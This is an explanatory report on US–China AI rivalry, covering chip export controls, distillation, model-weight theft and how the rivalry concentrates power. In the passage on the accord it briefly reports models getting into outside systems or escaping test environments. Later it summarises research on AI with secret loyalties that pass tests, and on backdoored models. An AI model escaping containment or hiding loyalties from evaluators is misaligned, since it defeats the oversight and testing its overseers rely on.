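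Large data centres are easier to police than smuggled chips. They stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. They also need new hardware every few years, so an operator that depends on Nvidia has a strong reason to obey. The main difficulty is identifying the customer. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary, which could use a reseller that rents from the data centre. BIS requires operators to look for indirect Chinese ownership and control, but the company records they depend on may be incomplete or false.

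The results will also depend on how BIS uses its discretion. Rhodium Group considers a scenario in which Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting computing power, but only through the large American cloud providers. Washington could then see more of what the Chinese companies do and cut them off in a dispute, but China would keep much of the computing power. A strict licensing policy would take away more of it, but would give Chinese companies more reason to hide who they are.

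### Distillation

Controls on chips do not reach distillation directly, because a developer can collect a strong model's answers over the internet from an ordinary account.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors, so the immediate complaint is breach of contract.

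In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to the same report.

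The second view seems more plausible. A developer needs a capable model of its own before it can learn much from a stronger one, and building that model takes talent, data and compute. Distillation also can't explain methods that Chinese laboratories published before anyone else. It could still save them months on the hardest part of the work, because they can train their model on a leading model's good answers without repeating the expensive trial and error that produced those answers.

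In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't check its figures. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might make in a few weeks, which is why distillation is hard to stop.

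A developer can verify its customers, look for many accounts asking similar questions, and hide a model's reasoning steps. Each measure makes copying slower and more expensive but also inconveniences honest customers. Even a company that kept its best model private would only gain time, because a competitor could distil the next best one as soon as it went on sale.

### Theft of model weights

Stealing a model's weights would give China more than distillation can, because the thief would have the model itself and could remove its safeguards. A Chinese laboratory could match the capability of the best American model within days. It would still need chips to run the model for many users, and the copy would fall behind as American developers improved theirs. But a stolen model could do lasting harm if an intelligence agency used it to break into foreign networks or a laboratory used it to speed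 up its own research.

Little is publicly known about how well the laboratories could resist such a theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study led by Sella Nevo, identified 38 ways of attacking a laboratory, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and described five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand a determined operation by the most capable states. RAND judged that no laboratory could reach that level at the time, and that doing so would take years and government help.

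The laboratories have strengthened their defences since then, but they have promised less protection than RAND's highest level requires. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced measures meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state programmes aimed specifically at the company, which would include a serious attempt by Chinese intelligence. Insiders are also a danger at other companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

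Limiting how fast data can leave a building is one defence that does not depend on trusting employees. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours. If the laboratory allowed only one megabit a second out of the computers that hold the weights, the theft would take 93 days, giving security staff more time to notice. But the limit would not stop someone from carrying out a hard drive, and a laboratory that serves millions of customers has to keep copies of its weights in many data centres, each of which needs the same protection.

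American export law restricts model weights less than it did on paper in early 2025, because BIS removed the control list entry for them when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The change makes little difference to spies, who would be breaking other laws anyway, but an American company no longer needs a licence under that entry to place a closed model in a foreign data centre.

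## Whether export controls widen or narrow the gap

Export controls widen the gap in compute now by limiting Chinese developers' access to chips, but they can narrow it later because they push those developers to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to make better chips. Supporters of the controls think the shortage will last long enough to matter, while opponents think it will end with a Chinese chip industry that Washington can no longer influence.

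### The case for controls

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion, made the fullest case in its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*. The argument has four premises:

1. Compute is the input that limits progress in AI. Talent, data and clever algorithms achieve little without it.
2. China cannot soon make enough good chips to replace the American ones it would lose.
3. Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, all of which the United States can curb.
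4. Acting now could therefore secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

Demand for hardware is growing. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites experts who think a leading model could need millions by 2030. Anthropic argues that the side with more compute also finds more of the better algorithms, because researchers find them by running experiments. That would make it harder for a country short of chips to compensate with better algorithms.

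Anthropic bases its view of Chinese production on the forecast that Huawei's output will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, so the controls did not create China's wish for self-reliance.

Parrack's estimate of the American advantage in research speed implies that a six-month lag would grow to about 17 months in two years if neither side learned from the other. At the much slower pace that Epoch AI recorded up to May 2026, the lag would reach only nine or ten months. Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months for the American lead therefore depends on stopping distillation as well as denying China chips.

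### The case against

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but was back by early December, when two House committees questioned him. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build scale, technology and standards. He compared this to 5G, where he thinks the United States gave up its leadership. In 2025 he had valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

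Two days later, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. His disagreement with Anthropic is therefore mainly about whether to sell China less advanced chips.

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China gives Washington leverage. Chinese engineers who write their programs for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch, so they would keep buying, and Washington could threaten to cut them off in a dispute. On this view, if Washington cuts them off now, they will rewrite their programs for Huawei's chips, and Washington will no longer have that leverage.

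The lost sales are also large. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which favours controls, notes that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls began. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that American companies pay to comply with the rules and may lose customers to foreign suppliers whose governments are less strict.

Huawei is short of AI chips, which makes the comparison with 5G weaker than it looks. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. Selling Nvidia chips to China could even help Huawei abroad. Anthropic imagines a scenario in which Chinese companies use American chips at home and export Chinese-made ones. Huawei is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times'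 2026 article *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding warns that controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead chipmakers to rearrange their supply chains so that later controls have no effect. He thinks these drawbacks matter more, and the benefits less, if AI takes at least a decade to change national power. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* likewise treats the speed of AI progress as the central question in the dispute.

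For example, suppose strict controls keep China short of compute until 2032, after which it supplies itself, while looser controls would leave it partly dependent on American chips until 2040. If AI transforms military power in 2029, strict controls give the United States its largest advantage at that time. If the transformation comes in 2037, China under strict controls no longer needs American chips, and the United States has given up that leverage for little benefit.

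### Whether China lacks the will or the means

Export controls can speed up Chinese chip production only if more money and determination would help. The state has had plenty of both since it set up the Big Fund in 2014. If the obstacle is chipmaking machines and memory that China cannot buy or make, extra determination will achieve less.

McGuire's analysis from December 2025, which gives the same percentages as Anthropic, has two cases for Huawei's output:

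| Year | Huawei AI chips, median case | Huawei AI chips, high case | Nvidia AI chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share falls to 1% in 2027. Huawei's chip count grows faster than Nvidia's in both cases, but its share falls because Nvidia's chips improve much more. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

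This forecast is partly out of date because it assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950 chips in 2027 and launch the stronger Ascend 960 at the end of that year. In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch one version of the 960, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Even if every chip Huawei made in 2027 were twice as powerful as a 950, its share would rise only from 2% to 4%. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

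Chinese chips had been catching up before. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn’t About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* found that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but that Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. However, some of that progress relied on Taiwan. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C contains two dies, so that was enough for nearly 1.5 million chips, well above the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Chinese factories may have made the dies for relatively few of the chips sold.

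Memory also limits Huawei's chip output, though this could change quickly. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. With enough memory, the same dies would make 750,000 chips. Huawei is developing its own memory, and success could raise its output several-fold without new lithography machines.

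Figures for the Chinese chip industry as a whole are less informative. Tao reports that SMIC's monthly capacity rose by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but this total includes its older and simpler chips. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) relays a claim by Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. But Nvidia can sell very little there, so Huawei could lead the market even if China as a whole were short of chips.

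McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type, but the best that Chinese factories can still buy. The ban would make China more determined to build its own machines, but it would also make it harder for China to produce chips in the meantime.

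### What Chinese developers say and do

Chinese AI companies mostly confirm that the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper from December 2025. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of supplying controlled American chips as "huge, really huge". The executive also denied that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. These companies have a reason to stress their need because they want American chips, but doing so also tells Washington that its controls work.

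Even analysts quoted in Chinese state media accept part of this. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms specialist, told Tao that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". Another analyst, Ma Jihua, expected that a long halt in Nvidia shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips. Both could be right, since Chinese chips may be good enough to run existing models but not to train the next ones.

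Opponents of controls often point to DeepSeek's efficiency. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* notes that DeepSeek's R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 without the best chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from February 2025, describes the resulting argument that denying hardware achieves little if better algorithms can replace it.

But efficiency does not by itself narrow the gap. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that doubles the output of every chip. If both countries use it, they can do the work of 18 units and two, so the ratio is still nine to one. China does gain if the method works best on weaker chips, if its laboratories keep the method secret, or if two units are enough for some important task. For example, a model that can find dangerous software flaws is just as useful to a spy agency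 even if the other side can run nine times as many copies.

It is also unclear how much of the gap the controls explain. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. These figures imply that American companies obtained about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6). At equal prices, the ratio would still have been about four to one, so the difference in spending would account for most of the gap.

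McGuire attributes the low spending to the controls, because Chinese cloud companies cannot spend money on chips they are not allowed to buy. But the Associated Press article *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in a year to $7.6 billion in the quarter to September. Alibaba evidently still had plenty to spend on, including its own chips. However, this spending came before the November rule on remote access, which Alibaba warned could affect its plans for new data centres.

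The first forecasts since that rule suggest it will slow Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.5, which Zhipu AI was expected to release in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes the developers' difficulties both to the rule and to American companies' efforts to prevent distillation. If Chinese models fall behind, it will therefore be hard to tell how much the loss of chips contributed.

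### Rhodium's two scenarios

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how American policy and Chinese chip production could together affect the gap up to 2030. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies could keep renting compute from the large American cloud providers. Strict enforcement would cut off remote access, smuggled chips and H200 sales.

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
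|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Without strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects a ratio of 6 in 2027. The transactional scenario starts slightly above that, probably because Rhodium assumes any coherent policy must first stop smuggling and unsupervised renting.

In 2027 the result depends mainly on China's access to American chips, because Chinese factories cannot expand much in a year. By 2030, access and production matter about equally. If American compute is set at 100 units in every case, China has about 6 units when the ratio of American to Chinese compute is 17, 20 when it is 5, and 33 when it is 3. Fast-growing Chinese production adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, and access to American compute also adds 13 or 14, whether Chinese production is weak or strong.

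On Rhodium Group's figures, strict controls would not narrow the gap by 2030 even if they backfired completely, with strict enforcement causing Chinese chip production to grow rapidly when a transactional policy would have kept it weak. The ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy, and the United States would have a larger advantage until then under strict enforcement. Strict controls could still narrow the gap later, because China would have a large chip industry that it might otherwise have lacked.

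The estimate for 2027 is less certain than it looks because nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies get from abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the rented amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. If strict enforcement would remove twice as much compute as Rhodium Group's figures imply, the ratio without enforcement would be 4, and enforcement would triple it instead of doubling it.

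There is also new evidence of large-scale smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The estimate is based partly on trade records, in which China reports far more servers of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan reports sending there. Many of those are ordinary servers, so the records alone cannot give a reliable count of AI chips. Seizing chips already in China is practically impossible, so even perfect enforcement would reduce this part of the supply only as the chips aged.

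### China's countermeasures

Beijing also restricts its companies' purchases of American chips. In accounts that EconoTimes cites, Nvidia said Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s it had American licences to sell. Sales of the chip to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July 2026. When Trump approved the sales, McGuire warned that if China bought three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far lower.

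McGuire thought China had almost certainly refused the weaker H20 in order to get better chips. Yet Beijing kept limiting purchases after Washington offered the H200. It may have been holding out for even better chips, but its behaviour also fits a policy of protecting demand for Huawei's chips, even if that somewhat hurts Chinese AI developers.

Beijing's willingness to give up American chips weakens the arguments both for and against export controls. Nvidia's plan to keep China dependent on its chips cannot work well if Beijing refuses to rely on them. But the controls also deny China less than their supporters suppose if Beijing would have turned away many of the chips anyway. Rhodium Group calls the pattern "recursive self-denial" because Beijing gives up American chips for self-reliance, while supporters of strict controls in Washington give up Chinese revenue to protect a lead.

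China's other main countermeasure is its control of minerals. Rhodium Group rates China as dominant in critical raw materials, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. In October 2025, Beijing announced and then postponed a rare-earth licence rule that, like the American rule on foreign-made chips, covers goods made in other countries.

China's mineral export controls can be effective without causing a shortage. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict enforcement of its own export controls. If so, the threat preserves some of Chinese companies' access to American compute.

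Carrying out the threat would hurt China more than making it, because buyers would pay for new mines and refineries elsewhere and look for substitutes, much as Chinese companies have turned to Huawei. New mines would take years to open, so China could do a lot of damage first. However, a manufacturer that uses only small amounts of a metal can store several years' supply, whereas stored AI chips quickly become outdated.

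### One dominant country or two supply chains

Controls would concentrate AI-derived power in the United States if China's chip production stayed weak while AI quickly became important. That would require the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict machines and repairs for years, and Chinese firms to keep struggling with high-bandwidth memory. Washington would also have to stop China from getting around the controls through smuggling, renting and distillation, and keep the controls in place if China cut off minerals. If all this happened, the ratio could reach 17 by 2030, and American companies would have most of the compute just as AI was doing much of the research.

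Two separate supply chains are more likely if China solves its memory problem and either learns to make enough chips with older lithography machines or builds better machines. Huawei would then have a home market that both governments had protected for it, Washington by banning Nvidia's best chips and Beijing by discouraging purchases of the rest. Chinese developers could stop depending on American chips once Chinese ones were good enough and plentiful enough, even if they did not match Nvidia's.

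Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between its two scenarios is most likely. This could be the worst course for supporters of controls, because the threat of being cut off would keep China investing in its own chips while gaps in enforcement kept its laboratories supplied until those chips were ready.

The same ratio can also reflect very different amounts of power. The United States could have five times China's compute in 2030 in either of two cases. If China made few chips and rented American ones, Washington could raise the ratio to about 17 by ending the rentals. If China made many chips but could no longer get American ones, Washington could cut off only the foreign machines and parts that Chinese factories still needed.

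## How rivalry shifts power inside each country

Export controls affect how much compute each country has. The rivalry behind them also affects who controls AI within each country, because leaders can use a foreign threat to justify steps that people would otherwise resist. The argument has four premises:

1. Leaders persuade others that a foreign rival may win in AI and that losing would be dangerous.
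2. They use the threat to justify working faster, keeping more secret and putting AI development under fewer people.
3. Regulators, informed outsiders and independent competitors are the main checks on whoever controls the AI, and these steps weaken them.
4. The checks do not fully return when the threat fades, because the people who gained power can resist giving it up.

If the argument is right, a country could win the rivalry and leave its own citizens with less say. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won an AI race might not stay stable internally.

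American companies have already used the rivalry to argue for lighter regulation and to gain political influence, and American officials have cited national security when giving orders to AI companies. But neither country has merged its leading laboratories, and no ruler has replaced an army with machines.

### Exemption from regulation

Regulation takes time, so its opponents can argue that it helps the rival country. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of American hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives often appealed to competition between countries. One witness, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned against adopting the kind of rules China has. Opponents can therefore cite China whatever its rules are, arguing that regulation would put American companies at a disadvantage if Chinese companies face few rules,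 and that it looks authoritarian if they face many.

The main American response to AI safety failures in 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that develop frontier models should have four layers of control:

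- Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not break into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord created no legal requirements, although three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems or out of their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The comparison overstates the accord's force, because a constitution normally gives courts or legislatures power over those it binds, and no outside body can punish a company for breaking this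 agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Twelve days earlier, Karpf (2026) had criticised a related proposal in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei had suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees, and he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also expected evaluators on ordinary salaries to apply for jobs at the companies they were evaluating. Outside auditors may still find problems that a company has missed, and the accord does not rule out later laws.

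Rivalry with China is one cause of this light regulation. Trump cancelled the signing of a security order in May, citing the American lead. But companies have commercial reasons to avoid rules, and his administration generally prefers deregulation, so the United States might have regulated AI lightly even without a Chinese competitor.

### Firms as national champions

A national champion is a company whose success a government treats as the country's own. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the technology industry has used the story to influence policy. According to a Transformer article based on their research, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials at a 2017 meeting that China had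 started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Military suppliers had more success. The data-analysis company Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares training data, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon might have bought much of this anyway, so it is unclear how much the warnings about China contributed.

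People and money also connect the industry to the government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. The fund opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

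The largest AI companies depend on Washington more for permissions than for money. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those awards are small compared with the $650 billion that four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Government decisions on power supplies, exports and liability matter far more to the industry, and officials can use each of them to bargain.

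In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump intervened. Huang had left amid reports of alleged affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia's chairman told investors on 17 November that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump publicly argued for his return over the following days. The news site Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Trump also phoned a board meeting to make the case.

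On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. They said that "senior levels of the United States government" had given them input and that they were confident his return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials knew of nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law. Federal authorities were still investigating Nvidia's business practices.

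The White House's communications director said Trump was "totally involved", but his call may not have decided the outcome. The directors also had a commercial reason to want Huang back, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% that day. Still, the board had good reason to listen to the president. Nvidia needs export licences from his administration, and the government takes 25% of the company's revenue from H200 sales to China, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

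The affair increased the president's influence over a private company and gave its CEO a powerful protector. Rivalry with China also hurt Huang, since suspicion of Chinese spying contributed to his departure. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that officials spent a weekend planning his return and attributes Trump's push to economic concerns. The episode is therefore better evidence that Nvidia's economic importance has tied it to the White House than that fear of China has.

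### Secrecy and orders in the name of security

Rivalry gives governments and companies a reason to withhold information, and outsiders can't check what they don't know about. Vice President Harry Truman did not learn the details of the Manhattan Project until after he became president in April 1945. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the project did not know what the money was for.

American AI development is much more open, but officials have already used national security to make a major decision with little public explanation. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the department's concern.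 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The shutdown was brief.

Companies also keep secrets, as Anthropic did when it cut evidence from METR's report on its research. If a government later classified such information, a company could face criminal penalties for publishing it, and employees would take a much greater risk by exposing misconduct.

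The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how security claims can affect court decisions. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Anthropic challenged one label in a federal court in California and the other in an appeals court in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label challenged there. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

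That war was with Iran, so the ruling does not show that competition with China makes judges defer to the government. But judges could apply the same reasoning to a long contest with China if they accepted that the country was in constant danger. To Segal, the Pentagon appeared to be trying to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. He notes that the military was using Claude in its Iran operations at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model was a security risk.

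### Merging the laboratories

A government could go further and combine its leading laboratories into one national project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI before China. The commission also proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress could provide for these contracts without merging the companies. The large American AI companies were still competing in December 2026.

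Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the case for merging Western AGI projects. A single project would end the race between Western laboratories, which can push them to neglect safety. The government could protect the project with its best security and would have fewer separate computer systems to defend. Combining the laboratories' compute might also increase the lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down at a dangerous point.

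Each benefit might be offset by a drawback. Competing companies have some reason to examine one another's models and publish safety research, and a merger would remove that reason. The merged project would be a more valuable target, so it would attract more determined spies. China might speed up its own work or try to obstruct the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, pausing might also be politically harder.

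It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Its leaders would have more resources, and fewer outside experts could expose misconduct. Without competitors, they would have less reason to sell their best AI, so the public would have weaker systems than the project did. They would also work more closely with the government. Forethought points out that there is only one president, who can't follow several projects as closely as one.

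A government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by limiting the project's political activity. But a powerful project could ignore or change such rules. Even without them, a company with competitors has to keep its customers to survive. Forethought guesses that a single project would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very uncertain.

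Parrack's estimates of compute and research speed suggest why governments might merge their laboratories anyway. Suppose five American laboratories share nine units of compute equally, and China's largest laboratory has about half of China's one unit. The table shows the leading American project's speed as a multiple of the leading Chinese project's, assuming that speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.51.

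| | China keeps its laboratories separate | China merges them |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps its laboratories separate** | 1.9 | 1.35 |
| **United States merges them** | 4.3 | 3.1 |

If only speed mattered, each government would do better by merging its laboratories whatever the other did, so each country would end up with a single national project. The United States would gain more because its compute is now spread across more laboratories, but bureaucracy could easily cancel the gain. If it made the merged American project 40% slower, the 3.1 would fall back to 1.9. The table also leaves out theft, sabotage and the value of trying several research approaches at once.

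### AI in place of officials and soldiers

A national project would still need many people, any of whom could refuse an order or reveal it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty that passes tests and shows itself only later.
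- A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

A plot is less likely to be exposed when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators choose people they trust, so the real difference is smaller, but a smaller group still has fewer people who might object.

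International rivalry could speed up each change. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with another country leads a military to buy robot soldiers quickly. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first if the two conflict. Later the head of state gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. A government could also restrict its best AI to a few officials to keep it from foreign spies, which would give those officials an advantage over everyone else at home.

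This mechanism is still a prediction. Forethought says it needs AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Models have improved greatly since then, but armies adopt machines slowly, and the public would probably notice a robot army. Software that does the work of officials could spread sooner because it needs no new factories. Researchers have built experimental models with a harmful goal that stays hidden until a particular signal appears, so secret loyalties have at least a laboratory precedent.

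Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI provides for buying from several suppliers, which makes it harder for one developer to control the whole military. But it also bans companies from disabling their AI without approval, which removes one possible obstacle to an unlawful order from the government. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and making sure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

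### Party control and surveillance in China

The Chinese Communist Party has many ways to control AI companies, and most predate the current rivalry. Party rules call for a party branch in any firm with at least three party members. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

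Other controls are more directly connected to foreign competition. Beijing has reportedly advised AI leaders not to travel to the United States. This protects information, but it also makes them more dependent on the state by limiting their contacts abroad and their chances of leaving. In spring 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China. Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, places the decision among Beijing's moves before the Trump–Xi summit in May. Within China, the decision gave officials a say over where founders could take their company.

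State investment gives the Chinese government further influence. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Beijing's spending on domestic chips in the tens of billions of dollars, with uneven returns. American export controls have probably increased this influence, because companies that can't buy foreign chips have to rely more on state-financed suppliers. Yet *China's AI Policies* (2026) describes the Chinese industry as more distributed than the American one, with the central government coordinating many companies.

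The rivalry has sometimes strengthened Chinese companies' position with their own government. In late 2020 regulators stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the start of a long campaign against large internet companies. In February 2025, weeks after the release of DeepSeek's R1, Xi held a public meeting with business leaders that included Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. The government has a reason to treat technology companies better when it needs them to compete abroad, but it can still reverse that policy.

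Automated repression already exists in China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared records of local protests with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. It found that officials bought more of these systems after unrest, and that the purchases made later protests less likely. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software, including products for private customers, so surveillance helped build the AI industry, which in turn improved surveillance.

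These purchases responded to protests, and the party would want to prevent protests even if the United States had no AI industry. Rivalry may still contribute by making the government more willing to support the companies involved and quicker to treat dissent as foreign interference. The evidence from China that AI can help a ruler is much stronger than the evidence that competition with the United States caused the ruler to use it.

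### What keeps power divided

Rivalry can also spread power within a country. American laboratories compete with one another as well as with China, and customers can switch between them. A president who wants the strongest possible industry may hesitate to damage a successful company, even one he dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this protection is limited, but the company kept its commercial business and signed the White House accord with its competitors.

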